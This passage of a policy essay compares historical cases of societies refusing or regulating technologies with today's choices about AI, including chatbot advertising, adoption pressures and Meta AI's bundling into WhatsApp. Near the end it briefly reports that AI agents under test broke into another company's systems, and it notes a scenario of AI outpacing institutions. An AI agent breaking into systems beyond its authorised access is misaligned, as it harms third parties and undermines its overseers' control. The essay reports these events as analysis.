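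The negotiators worried that some countries might profit by staying out, so they barred members from trading CFCs with non-members. Richer members later paid into a fund that helped poorer ones replace their equipment. Every country eventually joined. There has been some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover in about 2066.

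The phase-out of CFCs is the best evidence that a society can still correct a technology after it has become part of daily life. But the public had very little to give up, since families did not care which gas cooled their refrigerators. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years, but it could also sell the substitutes, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. The closest equivalent for social media would be a rule that users hardly notice, such as a limit on how long a platform may store their data, whereas they would notice at once if a government changed their feeds.

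### Supersonic flight over land

Planes that fly faster than sound make a boom that people hear on the ground. In 1964 the US government had jets fly over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months to see how residents would react. By the end, about a quarter of them said they could not live with the noise. Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over sonic booms in 1968, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, attributes the ban to opinion surveys about noise, while Aerospace America attributes it to complaints about annoyance and damage from military tests. On either account, the FAA was responding to people who might never fly on a supersonic plane, and non-users of social media have rarely had that much influence.

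The ban has lasted 53 years and may soon end. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it, and a year later the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposed replacing it with a performance standard. An aircraft could fly faster than sound if the pressure of its boom at ground level was at most 0.11 pounds per square foot, as Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* explains. Concorde's boom measured about 1.9. The FAA also plans a rule on takeoff and landing noise and hopes to finish both rules by mid-2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*.

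The proposal would still protect people on the ground from loud booms, which was the ban's main purpose, but would drop a speed limit that applied however quiet the aircraft was. That limit may have delayed quieter designs, since nobody could sell a quiet supersonic jet for routes across the United States. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes a similar effect in nuclear power, where companies built fewer plants and so learned less about building them cheaply and safely.

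One change disadvantages the public. Aerospace America points out that the new standard measures pressure rather than human annoyance, even though annoyance led to the ban.

Even without the ban, high costs might have kept airlines from buying Concorde. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, before the ban took effect. The plane burned a great deal of fuel for each passenger, and only 14 ever entered airline service.

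### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) soybeans and corn on a large scale in 1996. The White House had decided ten years earlier that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to deal with such crops. GM varieties now make up more than 90% of the corn, soybeans and cotton that American farmers plant.

The same companies wanted to sell the same kinds of seed in Europe, with nearly the opposite result. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products in 1999 after an outcry from customers. Several governments began blocking new approvals in 1998, and no GM crop or food was approved again until 2004. European law then required labels on GM food, and since 2015 it has let each member state ban growing EU-approved GM crops. More than half have done so. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially,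 an insect-resistant corn, mostly in Spain.

Europe rejected GM crops less completely than these figures suggest, because its farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soy. The procedure was also a flawed example of collective choice, because national governments often failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject a crop, which left the decision to the European Commission. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the EU's delays had broken trade rules, but European farmers still plant very little GM seed.

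Europe's decision may have been a mistake. A large 2016 review by the US National Academies found that GM foods on the market appeared to be as safe as conventional ones. Someone who thinks Europe was wrong can still accept that Europeans had a choice.

Europe is now loosening its rules on gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA without necessarily adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM law. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new rules. These would exempt plants from most of the GM law if they have a limited number of changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could also produce, unless they were edited to tolerate herbicides. Bags of seed from exempt plants would need a label, but food made from the plants would not.

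### Electricity and the motor car

Cloning, CFCs, supersonic jets and GM seeds each have a fairly narrow use. Electricity and the motor car spread through most of the economy, and no industrial country rejected either outright. Governments still decided much about how people would live with them.

Electric lighting came to New York in 1882, and companies soon strung wires over the streets. In October 1889 a repairman named John Feeks was electrocuted in the wires above a lunchtime crowd. Within months, the city was cutting down overhead lines. In 1897 American insurers, engineers and electrical companies agreed on a national wiring code, when very few homes had electricity. By 1920 only about a third did. Insurers had a reason to act early because they paid for fire damage. Protection against shocks took longer, and the code did not require automatic cutoffs for bathroom outlets until 1975.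 Britain issued special rules for electricity in factories in 1908.

Governments helped decide who got electricity. In the mid-1930s about one American farm in ten had it, because private companies saw little profit in running lines across the countryside. From 1935 the federal government lent farmers' cooperatives money to build the lines themselves, and within twenty years more than nine farms in ten had power. Countries also chose different forms of ownership. France nationalized most of its electricity industry in 1946, while most Americans still buy power from private companies whose prices the states regulate.

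A few places refused the car for a while. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned it in 1900, and voters there repeatedly chose to keep the ban before lifting it in 1925. In 1923 some 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited its speed to 25 miles an hour. Carmakers and dealers campaigned hard against the proposal, and the city's voters rejected it.

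Safety rules for cars came much later than wiring codes. By the end of the 1920s, there was about one car for every five Americans, but the federal government first required seat belts in new cars in 1968, roughly 40 years later. In 1984, New York became the first state to require adults to wear them. The Australian state of Victoria had done so in 1970, and Britain in 1983. Aircraft had lap belts long before cars did, so the delay was not mainly because seat belts hadn't been invented. Unlike fire insurers, who paid for fire damage, carmakers did not pay for most of the deaths in car crashes.

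Between 1921 and 1966, American road deaths per mile driven fell by more than three quarters as roads, cars and drivers improved. But about 51,000 people still died in 1966, and many of them would have survived with a seat belt.

Governments also shaped how much people needed a car. In 1956 the US federal government agreed to pay 90% of the cost of a 41,000-mile highway network. Dutch parents protested in the 1970s about the number of children killed by cars, and towns there later built networks of cycle paths. The Dutch still own plenty of cars but make about a quarter of their trips by bicycle. Unlike the households in the town that lost its buses, they have a good alternative to driving that other people's car use has not taken away.

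### Five conditions that may make steering easier

The table compares the cases on five conditions that could plausibly help a society refuse or redirect a technology. The ratings for GM crops are for Europe, and those for social media are for the period when Facebook was spreading. All the ratings are matters of judgment.

| | Few producers | Visible harm | Workable substitute | Little gain for a rival who defects | Physical point of control | Result |
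|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Yes | In animals | Yes | Yes | Partly: laboratories and clinics | Refused so far |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, from 1985 | Yes, after some years | Yes, once the treaty restricted trade | Yes: chemical plants | Phased out |
| Supersonic flight over land | Yes | Yes | Yes: slower jets | Yes | Yes: airspace | Refused since 1973, now under review |
| GM crops | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes: seed approval | Farming mostly refused, imports accepted |
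| Electricity | Locally | Yes | No | No | Yes: power stations and wires | Accepted, with rules |
| Motor car | Many at first, then few | Yes | In cities | No | Yes: roads and factories | Accepted, with late safety rules |
| Social media | Yes | Disputed | Partly | Yes for most countries, no for companies | Partly: app stores and networks | Accepted, with few early rules |

Visible harm seems to explain little about whether people accept a technology. Cars spread even though they killed people in public every day, and Europeans kept GM crops out of most of their fields without good evidence that the food hurt anyone. Visible harm seems to matter more for safety rules, as with the wires over New York.

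Having few producers and a point of control doesn't separate the refused technologies from the accepted ones either. These conditions help a government enforce a decision it has already made. Sandberg's history of failed bans includes several cases that lacked them. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption, but people could copy the code and send it anywhere. Social media is easier to control because, although a few students can write the software, they can't copy Facebook's members, and a company with a billion members is hard to hide.

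Societies have tended to refuse a technology when it had a workable substitute and a rival that used it anyway would gain little. Cloning, CFCs, supersonic flight and GM crops met both conditions, at least by the time the decision took hold, while electricity met neither. This fits Dafoe's theory that competition closes off choices, but the theory still leaves many choices open, since some technologies give little competitive advantage. A country without supersonic flights over its interior, for example, loses only a few hours on some journeys.

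By these standards, early social media looks more like GM crops than electricity. Most countries would have lost little ground to their rivals by setting firm conditions on it. People could also keep in touch by email and telephone, though these were weaker substitutes for someone whose friends had all joined.

The table leaves out how many people already depended on each technology when someone tried to stop it. For social media, that number grew very quickly. In 2006 an American government that restricted Facebook would have annoyed several million students. By 2025 neither Biden nor Trump was willing to cut off TikTok. CFCs are the only technology in the table that governments removed after it had reached most homes in rich countries, and they could do so because people could still have refrigerators without CFCs.

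With only seven cases, somebody could choose five other conditions and find an equally convincing pattern. Sandberg, whose conditions are somewhat different, thinks bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, or its use is obvious; when few people want the technology; and when decisions and enforcement are centralized. He would probably say that the most obvious difference between cloning and cars is that hardly anyone wanted a clone. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

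### Why lists of refused technologies can mislead

Grace wrote her essay to argue that deliberately slowing AI would not be radical. Besides human cloning, her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food. She also notes that US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces pushing against restraint are "feebler than commonly thought".

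AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, has tried to examine such cases more systematically through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect them. By October 2023, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It listed CFCs and GM crops only as plausible cases that the project had not investigated.

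The three case studies involve enormous sums. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. It traces the lack of research largely to opposition from climate scientists and activists. But no company could charge the whole world for the benefit, so it may not have tempted anyone in particular. Similarly, AI Impacts doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by having a COVID vaccine two months sooner. It says this uncertainty about who would have gained is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

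When the group posted its findings on the forum LessWrong as *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, one commenter also wrote that the claim about faster COVID vaccines made it hard to appreciate the rest. The claim does depend on what would have happened if regulators had approved the trials early and factories had been ready to make the doses, which nobody can observe. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective. If that is right, the two countries gained less from moving early than one might have feared.

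A deeper problem is that the project finds such cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, which is a sensible way to find examples but a poor way to learn how common they are. Suppose a researcher finds 20 technologies that societies resisted. That is half of the total if people seriously considered 40 technologies in that period, but one in 200 if they considered 4,000, and the researcher couldn't tell which from the list alone.

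The record may also omit cases of restraint. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that we underestimate restraint because weapons and machines that nobody built get little attention. Most people have heard of the countries that acquired nuclear weapons, but far fewer know that, by Maas's count, between 31 and 38 states undertook or considered nuclear weapons programs and most of them gave up. His other examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet plan for an early internet. People who do remember such projects can easily assume that they could never have worked.

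That assumption is sometimes right, though. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to separate, and several of his examples show why. He says that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because Americans came to see gasoline cars as more masculine. A simpler explanation is that batteries held too little energy for long journeys. He also mentions a 250-year Tokugawa ban on firearms, which historians dispute. Sandberg warns that there is little evidence for another favorite example, the Ottoman ban on printing. People copy stories like these from one list to the next because they suit the argument, and few check them.

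Stopping a technology that was losing money anyway is very weak evidence that a society could stop a highly profitable one, as Facebook was by the time most governments took notice. AI Impacts includes airships among its plausible cases, but airplanes were faster, and the *Hindenburg* burned in front of newsreel cameras in 1937. Had airships been cheap and quick, the public might have forgiven the fire, as it forgave the deaths caused by cars. Concorde raises the same doubt about the 1973 ban.

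Researchers could better estimate how often societies have steered technologies by following every item on a list drawn up for another purpose, such as the inventions that experts in 1960 expected by 2000. For each item, they would record whether it worked, whether anyone could have profited from it, and whether a law, a protest or a lack of customers held it back. Karpf did something like this on a small scale when he went through old issues of WIRED, although he then wrote about cloning because he found it especially instructive.

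Until someone counts how often societies refuse technologies, paired comparisons are safer than long lists. Americans and Europeans could buy similar GM seeds from the same companies in the same years, but they ended up with very different farms. New Yorkers got a wiring code before most of them had electricity at home, but drove for decades without seat belts. Even without a count, these cases show that people's decisions made a large difference to what they lived with.

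## How far the comparison with AI holds

ChatGPT spread much faster than Facebook did. Gardels's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* quotes figures from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and passed a billion monthly users in June, about three and a half years after OpenAI released it in November 2022. Facebook took more than eight and a half years to reach a billion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT every week by October 2026. Facebook had 57 million users in December 2007, when it was about the same age.

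Part of the gap comes from timing, since ChatGPT could reach people through smartphones they already owned. Among its rivals, Google's Gemini grew from 400 million to more than 900 million monthly users over a similar period, and Meta reported a billion for Meta AI, which it had built into apps people already used. These figures count anyone who asks a single question, so they are a better measure of how widely people have tried AI than of how much they depend on it. They still suggest that legislatures have less time than they had with Facebook.

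### Five attributes that AI shares with social media

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2024) list five attributes through which social media harmed society and which they think AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They think each can do good or harm, depending on who uses it and how. AI products have changed a lot since then, and some of the five now fit AI better than others.

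Their prediction about advertising came true within two years. In December 2024, Appel's *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* still counted the business model as a difference, since AI companies relied mainly on subscriptions. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. In less than 200 days the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by October they were available in 89 countries. But $1 billion is under 1% of what Meta earned from advertising in 2024, and OpenAI also sells subscriptions and business services.

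Schneier and Sanders worried most about ads inside the conversation, where a user could not tell whether a chatbot had recommended a toaster because it was good or because the manufacturer had paid. According to OpenAI's stated policy, that has not happened. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company labels ads, keeps them out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, and does not let them influence answers. But competition could weaken the policy. In April OpenAI started selling ads by the click, which makes it easy for advertisers to compare ChatGPT with Google and Instagram. *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (Battelle, 2026) argues that if the ads perform worse than rivals', OpenAI will have to change its products until the ads do better.

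OpenAI is paid by the click, so its incentive differs slightly from Facebook's, which was to increase hours of use. A short conversation about running shoes may earn OpenAI more than a long one about a breakup. It therefore has less reason to prolong conversations for their own sake and more reason to steer them toward shopping.

Surveillance has followed advertising on chatbots, as it did on social media. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that OpenAI uses a language model to work out what a person wants over several turns of a conversation before it auctions the ad space. A chatbot user may say outright that they are planning a move, which a social media company has to infer from clicks. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, traced code that advertisers install on their own sites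 and found that it lets OpenAI connect a visitor's browsing to a ChatGPT account. Retailers already install similar code for Meta and Google.

Advertisers can also upload email addresses and phone numbers to reach particular people on ChatGPT, according to Cox's *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that a list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target them, and that advertisers can't see who matched. The law already makes some difference in Europe, where OpenAI's privacy policy requires a user's consent before the company draws on past chats to personalize ads, although it can use the current chat without consent, according to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026).

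Virality is a weak point of comparison for chatbots, because a post can reach millions of strangers, while a chatbot's answer goes to the person who asked. In discussing virality, Schneier and Sanders mostly describe how AI makes social media posts easier to produce. They cite a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that someone appeared to be running with ChatGPT. That is a serious problem, but it comes from combining AI with platforms that already spread posts widely.

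Lock-in also works differently. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. Schneier and Sanders expect people to stay with an AI assistant because it has accumulated so much information about them that switching would be a nuisance, and because some will come to think of it as a friend or therapist. The right to move personal data between AI services, which they later proposed, would remove much of the nuisance but do little for someone attached to a particular chatbot.

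The evidence on monopolization is mixed. Three services have roughly a billion users each, and Gemini more than doubled its users while ChatGPT was already the leader, so no single service has won the market. But two of the three belong to Google and Meta, which were also giants of the previous era.

### Leaving alone costs less, but fewer people choose

Appel compares generative AI and social media on 21 features and finds that they match on 12. For example, both record what users do and adapt to them. The two differences that matter most for whether a society can steer AI are that chatbots do not connect users to one another and that people can use them for almost anything.

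A chatbot works just as well when nobody else has one, so a person who gives it up does not lose touch with anybody. Refusing to use it should therefore be a more realistic way for individuals to have a say than refusing Facebook was, and a government can restrict one chatbot without separating friends. But a useful chatbot also doesn't have to get through the fragile early stage in Granovetter's model, because each person can find it worthwhile on their own. People who refuse it also don't make it less attractive to anyone else.

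Individuals lose this advantage when somebody else decides to use the AI. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) describes how England's health service plans to introduce software in all care settings that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes. A patient may be able to object, but did not decide that the clinic should work this way. Likewise, a job applicant does not decide whether an employer uses software to rank résumés. By contrast, people became Facebook users only by opening an account.

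When institutions adopt AI, individual refusal has less effect, but public decisions are easier to make. Hospitals, schools and employers are far fewer than users, and they already answer to regulators and courts. The health service also answers to an elected government, so voters have more control over its software than they had over Facebook's feed. An AI company that sells to hospitals depends on regulated institutions, as Facebook did with Free Basics in India.

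### Rivalry, chips and early laws

Rivalry between countries was a weak reason to accept social media, but it is a much stronger one to accept AI. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that President Trump told other leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins AI "wins". A government that believes this will hesitate to slow its own companies, which is the pressure Dafoe's theory describes. But the pressure is much greater for some uses than others. A country might fall behind its rivals if its army or chip designers worked without AI, but it would hardly become weaker if its courts refused to let software decide who gets bail.

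AI also depends on equipment that is hard to hide. Companies train and run the largest models in data centers full of specialized chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales of such chips to China, a form of control that nobody had over Facebook's code. Local governments can also refuse to provide land or power for a data center.

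Control over chips weakens once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because people can copy it and run it on equipment they already have or can rent. This control also belongs mainly to the countries that design and make the chips. Portugal could not use chip exports to influence American AI companies, just as it could not change who owned Facebook.

Lawmakers have acted much earlier on AI than they did on social media. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and adopted it in 2024. Its Digital Services Act, which covers social media, came 18 years after Facebook launched. Public attention has come early too. Sinha writes that safety concerns took over the policy debate in September 2026, after a security incident at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone.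 By Sinha's count, something similar has happened at least once a year since 2023.

Early laws can still miss the problem. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that the AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked, were written to reduce measurable risks such as discrimination. They did little about business models that reward engagement over accuracy, or about a few companies' power over what people read. An early law can also fit later products badly, as Section 230 did. But legislators can amend an existing law, and Abiri's criticism suggests fairly specific additions.

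### Whether people use AI because others do

Chatbots have weak network effects, but they could still create a product market trap, because people who don't use them can lose out to competitors who do.

Suppose a college admits the top half of a class. One student uses a chatbot for her coursework, gains five marks and overtakes several classmates. If everyone does the same, all the marks rise by five and the ranking stays the same, but the class may have learned less. Each student still has a reason to use the chatbot, because anyone who stops will fall in the ranking.

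In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues looked for this pattern among parents of teenagers. In their main experiment, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay to give their child a three-month premium AI subscription that normally cost $60. The researchers used the random-offer procedure that economists had used to price Facebook. Parents gave a separate price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers told them that the price for the situation closest to the actual share would count.

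Parents offered about $1.83 more for every additional 10 percentage points of teenagers using AI. As that share rises from 20% to 80%, the offer rises by $11, or more than 60%.

The researchers also described a field experiment to about half the parents. In it, high school students with access to a chatbot later scored nearly 20% worse on quantitative reasoning without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, but they offered almost as much for the subscription as the other parents. They were more likely to favor a ban, however, with 57% saying they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had heard only about AI's benefits.

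Parents' higher offers are more likely to reflect fear of falling behind than a belief that AI must be good because other families used it. In further experiments, telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not significantly change how good they thought it was or reduce their support for a ban.

This is good evidence that other people's use adds to the demand for AI, but weaker evidence that most parents are in a trap. If the $11 increase is a little over 60%, the average parent would have paid about $18 when few other teenagers used AI and about $29 when most did. More than half of the $29 therefore did not depend on most other teenagers using AI. The researchers put a price only on using AI. They measured the wish to be rid of it with a hypothetical yes-or-no question, and people also say yes to such questions about luxury brands. Only about a fifth of the parents who supported a ban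 but let their own child use AI gave falling behind as a reason, although no other reason was more common.

The evidence about students and workers is thinner. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) reports that more than 80% of students at one selective American college were using AI for their studies within two years of ChatGPT's release, but use would also grow this quickly if students simply found AI useful. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that some workers use AI even when it slows them down and lie about how much it has helped. If so, their colleagues and managers will think AI is more useful than it is, which adds to the pressure to use it. *AI skills race driving coworker competition, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes workers comparing how fast they are adopting AI.

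Researchers could test whether workers are in a trap by repeating the student experiment about TikTok and Instagram with whole departments instead of campuses.

### Two models of how people get stuck

Two papers from 2026 use game theory to work out how people could get stuck with a way of using AI that they would not choose as a group. Neither reports observations of actual users, so the papers can show what follows from their assumptions but not whether people are getting stuck this way.

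Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models people who decide how much to check what an AI system gives them. Checking takes time, and an error that slips through often harms other people more than the person who missed it. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person can gain by checking less, but everyone is worse off when all do so because information becomes less reliable. In the model, shared rules, such as a newspaper requiring reporters to verify every AI-generated fact, can prevent this.

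Ercole's model of doctors leads in the other direction. A doctor can use a note-writing tool merely to save herself some typing, or reorganize her whole clinic around it and see more patients. Reorganizing is worth the trouble only if enough colleagues do it too, because otherwise the booking system still runs on the old timetable. The payoffs, slightly simplified, are:

value of light use = b₁ − c₁

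value of reorganizing = b₂ − c₂ + αΦ(e)

Here b is the direct benefit to the doctor and c is the cost. Φ(e) is the benefit to the whole system, which stays near zero until overall adoption, e, passes a threshold, and α is the doctor's share of that benefit. Suppose light use is worth 3 to her and reorganizing is worth −1. Once enough colleagues join to pass the threshold, her share of the wider benefit adds 6 to the value of reorganizing, bringing it to 5. She therefore sticks to light use below the threshold and reorganizes above it. Either situation can last indefinitely, and most doctors could stay with light use even though all of them would gain by reorganizing together.

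Hila's users adopt AI too readily, while Ercole's doctors adopt it too little, so we can't assume that collective problems always speed up the adoption of a technology. They speed it up when a person who goes first gains an advantage over others, and slow it when that person has to bear the burden of changing alone.

### Another media platform, or something broader

How far the comparison holds also depends on what kind of technology AI is. Abiri considers generative AI the next digital media platform after search engines and social networks, because a few companies again use algorithms and personal data to control what people read. On this view, Europe's platform rules are a better starting point for regulating it than the AI Act. The argument applies well to a person who asks ChatGPT about an election, but much less well to a bank that uses AI to write software.

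*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. It points out that societies developed libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, but only because people worked hard for them. The comparison is helpful, but the paper's argument that large models should not be thought of as agents has dated quickly. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which neither a printing press nor a Facebook feed could have done.

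Social media is therefore a good guide to consumer chatbots, especially free ones with ads, but a poor guide to AI that carries out tasks on its own. With that kind of AI, a society may need to decide what the system is allowed to do as well as what it shows people.

### How much time there is to choose

People who agree that AI is a general-purpose technology still disagree about how quickly it will change society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will change more slowly and that their speed will determine how quickly AI changes society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They don't think every such delay is good, and want to know whether some drug tests could safely be faster.

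If they are right, societies have time to make many decisions about AI before it becomes hard to change. Asking a chatbot for a recipe requires no change in how anybody works, so the rapid growth of ChatGPT does not necessarily contradict them. The doctors in Ercole's model install a tool without reorganizing their clinics, as this view would predict. Because these doctors are only modeled, they illustrate the view but do not confirm it.

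The opposing view is that AI could soon take over AI research. Better systems would then help build still better ones, and progress could outrun the institutions that are supposed to slow it. Kapoor and colleagues note that many heads of AI companies expect a century's progress within a few years. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the central question is whether AI will eventually be able to do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. If it can, an organization that is slow to change might lose to a new one with hardly any staff.

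Kapoor and colleagues have begun to test this by asking AI agents to do open-ended research. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. But the researchers also report rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve. One round of rejected papers is weak evidence about what AI will do in two years. Even if AI automates research, some delays would remain, because patients will still have to take a new drug for months before anyone knows its long-term effects.

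The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. A legislature probably has several years to decide how hospitals may use AI, and could revise its rules as it learns. It may have much less time to decide how far companies can let AI build its own successors. Waiting for better evidence is reasonable for the hospital rules but much riskier for the rules on AI research, where the Collingridge dilemma would be most severe.

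Extra time is also of little use unless somebody acts, as the continued lack of a general American privacy law shows.

### AI on the five historical conditions

Some uses of AI look like technologies that societies have managed to refuse, but AI as a whole does not. The table applies the five conditions from the historical cases to AI in general and to one narrow use, chatbots for schoolwork. As before, the ratings are judgments.

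| | AI as a whole | Chatbots for schoolwork |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes for the most advanced models, less so for older ones | Yes for the popular ones |
| Visible harm | Some, including break-ins by AI agents | Disputed |
| Workable substitute | For some tasks | Yes: learning without AI |
| Little gain for a rival who defects | No | Mostly for countries, no for students |
| Physical point of control | Yes: chips and data centers, but not copies of published models | In classrooms, not at home |

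The two conditions that mattered most in the historical cases were that a workable substitute existed and that a rival gained little by adopting the technology. AI as a whole largely fails both, so it is more like electricity than early social media. A country that tried to do without AI altogether would probably have to adopt it eventually. But governments still set rules for electricity, and they can do the same for AI through chips and data centers.

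Individual uses of AI can be much easier to refuse. Schools taught without chatbots until very recently, and a country that kept them out of coursework would lose little to its neighbors in the short run. But students compete with one another, so each gains by breaking the rule at home. A school can remove most of that gain by grading only work students do in the classroom.

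## Who decides how AI is deployed, and what could give the public a say

Companies make most of the decisions about deploying AI systems, which means putting them into use. These decisions include who a system is for, which tasks it is used for, what its defaults are and what checks apply to it. A school, for example, can choose to grade only classroom work, but it can't decide when a new chatbot comes out or whether one appears in the software its students already use.

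### Release dates and default settings

A developer chooses when to release a model, who may use it and what it will refuse to do. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution", the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a small team inside the company wrote it, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

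Companies can also add AI to popular software whose users never asked for it. Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, and raised the price. Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, took the company to court, alleging in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that Microsoft told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot and pay more, or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that left Copilot out. Microsoft apologized and offered refunds, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. If the allegation is right, the fact that customers kept paying doesn't show that they wanted Copilot, because they didn't know they could keep their subscription without it.

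### How Meta AI came to WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp. It built the assistant into the search bar and put a permanent blue circle on the chat list screen. BBC's *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off* reported that WhatsApp called the feature "entirely optional", although users could not remove it. Microsoft had recently faced a similar backlash over Recall, an always-on feature, and had let people disable it.

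WhatsApp was right that nobody has to tap the circle, but defaults matter a great deal at this scale. If an app has 2 billion users and one in 20 of them taps the circle in a given month, perhaps by accident, the assistant has 100 million monthly users, none of whom had to install it.

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation in July 2025 and searched the offices of Meta's Italian subsidiary. It suspected Meta of abusing WhatsApp's dominance by "imposing" the Meta AI assistant on users who had not asked for it. It also worried that users could become locked in, since Meta AI's answers seemed to become more useful as it gathered information about them.

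Until then, people could also use WhatsApp to chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia. On October 15, 2025, Meta announced terms that would exclude these rivals starting January 15, 2026. That December, the Italian Competition Authority (2025) imposed interim measures against the new terms, and the European Commission opened its own case. In March 2026, Meta let the rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission thought the fee was so high that it had the same effect as the ban.

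On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days and to maintain it during the investigation. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Ten percent of Meta's 2024 advertising revenue alone would be about $16 billion, more than 200 times the doubled penalty in Australia's age-limit law.

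Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and planned to appeal, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Meta had argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order might not last. A court suspended an earlier interim order, according to *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, and the Commission has yet to prove its main case.

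The Commission issued the order less than eight months after Meta's announcement, whereas the FTC's lawsuit over Instagram and WhatsApp took about five years to reach a ruling. The Commission moved quickly partly because of such delays. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told reporters that slow action in past technology markets might have let dominant companies become too entrenched to challenge. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) also stressed that Meta only had to return to what it had been doing until January. As with TikTok's rewards program, the regulator was reversing a recent change.

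The order protects a choice between assistants, but it does not require Meta to let people remove the blue circle. Italy closed its investigation the day before, because the Commission had extended its own to cover Italy (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). Competition law can give ChatGPT a fair chance on WhatsApp, but it is a clumsy way to find out whether people want an assistant in their messages at all. A rule requiring an off switch for every bundled assistant would address that question more directly.

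### Making it easier to leave

An off switch helps people who want no assistant. Others may want a different assistant but hesitate to start again with one that has no information about them. For example, a woman may have spent two years telling a chatbot about her diabetes, her job and her children's schools. Sanders and Schneier think regulators could require AI companies to let her move this information to a competitor.

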